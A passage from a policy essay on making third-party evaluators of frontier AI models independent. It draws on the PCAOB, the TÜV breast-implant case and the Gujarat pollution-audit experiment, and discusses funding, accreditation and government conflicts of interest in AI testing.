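A label also doesn't change who picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which suits models that change every few weeks. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators. The new body would oversee their employers, but a rule requiring audits would also bring those employers business.

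The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors review the files of finished audits to check whether the accountants had enough evidence for their opinion. They found too little evidence in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, it would be surprising if AI evaluators did better, because they lack the accounting profession's long history, agreed rules and two decades of inspection.

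The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would no longer choose their own. An evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about losing the client, because the client would have no say in the next assignment. The proposal's weakness is that the fees are opt-in. Developers with something to hide would have the most reason to stay out, so Congress or large customers would have to make membership hard to refuse.

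A pooled fund would keep developers from paying their assessors directly, without requiring a new federal body. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. They propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money. Developers may all prefer a fund that hires lenient assessors, so people from outside the industry should hold most of the votes in the fund.

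A pool of $50 million from each developer looks modest beside the $200 million or more a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest. It might pay for testing specific claims, but not for a permanent team inside every company.

### Accreditation and box-ticking

Accreditation already exists for other kinds of testing. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body examines a laboratory's methods, its records and how it estimates measurement error. It also sends assessors to watch staff perform specific tests. A related standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies and their impartiality. An AI evaluator could apply for accreditation under either standard without a new law.

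The standards would catch sloppy record-keeping and untested graders, but they are less suited to new methods. A laboratory can validate its test for lead in water once and use it for years, while an evaluator may have to rewrite a test of deception for each new model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist. Accrediting evaluators now could entrench weak methods, unless the accreditation covers how an evaluator develops and checks a test as well as the test itself.

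A certificate can also be issued after very little checking. Koivula and Tlaie take the TÜVs, German inspection and certification organisations, as their model. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. According to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The manufacturer had deceived TÜV Rheinland, as TÜV Rheinland maintained, but checking the silicone purchases might have been enough to expose the fraud.

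TÜV Rheinland had been following the rules as the court read them, which did not generally require it to make surprise visits or test the product. Any accreditation scheme for AI evaluators should therefore include unannounced checks and some direct testing of the evaluators' work, such as planting transcripts without their knowledge and rerunning evaluations.

### The Gujarat experiment

Plans to change who chooses and pays the auditor rest on one unusually good experiment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which ran for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now.

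The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were the "back-checks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

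The other 240 plants kept the old system. The researchers ran back-checks there too, to compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Auditors found 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the back-checks found 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just under the limit. Evidently, auditors often wrote down a number that would keep the client out of trouble, without measuring properly.

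Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear once the regulator knew how much they polluted.

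The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect. That uncertainty matters in practice for AI evaluators such as METR, which already takes no payment from developers. If payment was the main cause in Gujarat, METR already has the benefit of the reform, but if the fear of losing the next job mattered more, METR still has the problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to invite it again.

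Back-checks seem the easiest part to copy because a developer can keep the exact model that the evaluator tested, whereas a smokestack may emit something different three weeks later. A regulator could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tasks and publish how far the results differ. It could also check whether results across many evaluations cluster just under developers' thresholds, as the pollution readings did.

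Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, many interchangeable auditors and a legal limit in milligrams, while AI has only a handful of leading developers. A lottery among four or five evaluators might also assign a cybersecurity team to judge a biology test. Random assignment would therefore have to work within each specialty, where there may be only two candidates. Back-checks repeat a measurement, so they would do little to verify a conclusion such as METR's judgment that catastrophic risk was low.

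Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings on a large scale, while nothing public suggests that AI evaluators do. The reform would therefore have less dishonesty to remove, and I expect most of the gain to come from improving subtler choices, such as how hard an evaluator tries to elicit a model's capabilities when the client hopes for a low score.

Someone must also have the power to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas the Belfer Center's researchers found almost no binding government action on AI evaluations. Choosing evaluators better might make reports on AI models more accurate without changing developers' behaviour much.

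More inspections do not always help either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at a random half of their Gujarat plants and made the extra visits random. Compliance barely improved. The regulator's staff had already been choosing to visit the worst polluters, and the random visits mostly found smaller violations. An AI inspectorate with few staff should likewise let them choose most inspections based on what they suspect, and inspect a small random sample to catch what they don't.

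### Cost and scarce staff

Every layer of oversight draws on the same few experts. Someone able to judge whether METR elicited a model's full ability could probably work for METR, or for a developer at a much higher salary. Cooling-off periods and rotation make the shortage worse by keeping experienced people away from the companies they know best. Brundage and colleagues accept that the field has to grow quickly without losing quality, which is hard to do.

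An overseer needs fewer staff if it checks evaluators' finished work instead of repeating all of it. One engineer with the logs could recount the results and rerun a sample of tasks in a few days. Retired evaluators, academics and staff from other safety-critical industries could review the records, even if they could not have designed the test.

The cost of audits falls hardest on small developers. Desai warns that an expensive assurance process could shut them out, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California's laws would add a state system while national and international standards were still developing. Both concerns are reasons to limit compulsory audits to the most capable models. The cost argument is weak for the largest developers, because even Koivula and Tlaie's $50 million is 0.05% of the capital spending it comes from.

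### When the government is the sponsor

A government that commissions evaluations and also sets the rules has interests of its own. It may want a domestic company to beat foreign competitors, or it may want to avoid admitting that it approved a dangerous model.

The American evaluator, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May it reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June added a voluntary scheme with classified benchmarks and up to 30 days of government access, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains.

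Outsiders can see little of this work. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House said in August it would not publish its framework for vetting models, though it had shown the framework to developers. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings. Secrecy makes sense for the test tasks, since a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them, but it is much harder to justify for the criteria. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

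The centre is also poorly placed to resist pressure. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. The White House pushed out one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to The Next Web. Officials at the centre have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). This could bring the centre more influence and money, as some people think, but it would also put the staff who might show that self-policing had failed close to a White House that has praised it.

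In August, the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data from its scientific integrity policy, according to a senator's letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The letter is about economic and census statistics and does not show that anyone altered an AI evaluation. But an evaluator that had stopped publishing its findings would be a good place to restore those commitments.

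Medicine partly solves this problem by keeping the government's roles in separate agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsors trials and the FDA regulates them, although both belong to the health department. In 2015 FDA inspectors found serious faults in an NIH unit that made drugs for its own trials, including two vials contaminated with fungus, and NIH suspended production there. The department's inspector general and Congress also oversee the FDA. The inspector general exposed the agency's 1% inspection rate, and a congressional committee took sworn testimony about its handling of Ketek.

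Britain has a similar separation by default, because UK AISI tests models but has no power to regulate them. However, UK AISI belongs to a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in the country. The EU's AI Office combines more roles. It is drafting the criteria for evaluators, it can appoint experts to test a model, and it prepares enforcement against developers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

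Courts and legislators can ask why an agency ignored a result, but few of them could tell whether the result was right. Another government's evaluator could check that. The American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each could instead independently rerun a random sample of the other's tasks with its own prompts and graders, which would be similar to Gujarat's back-checks.
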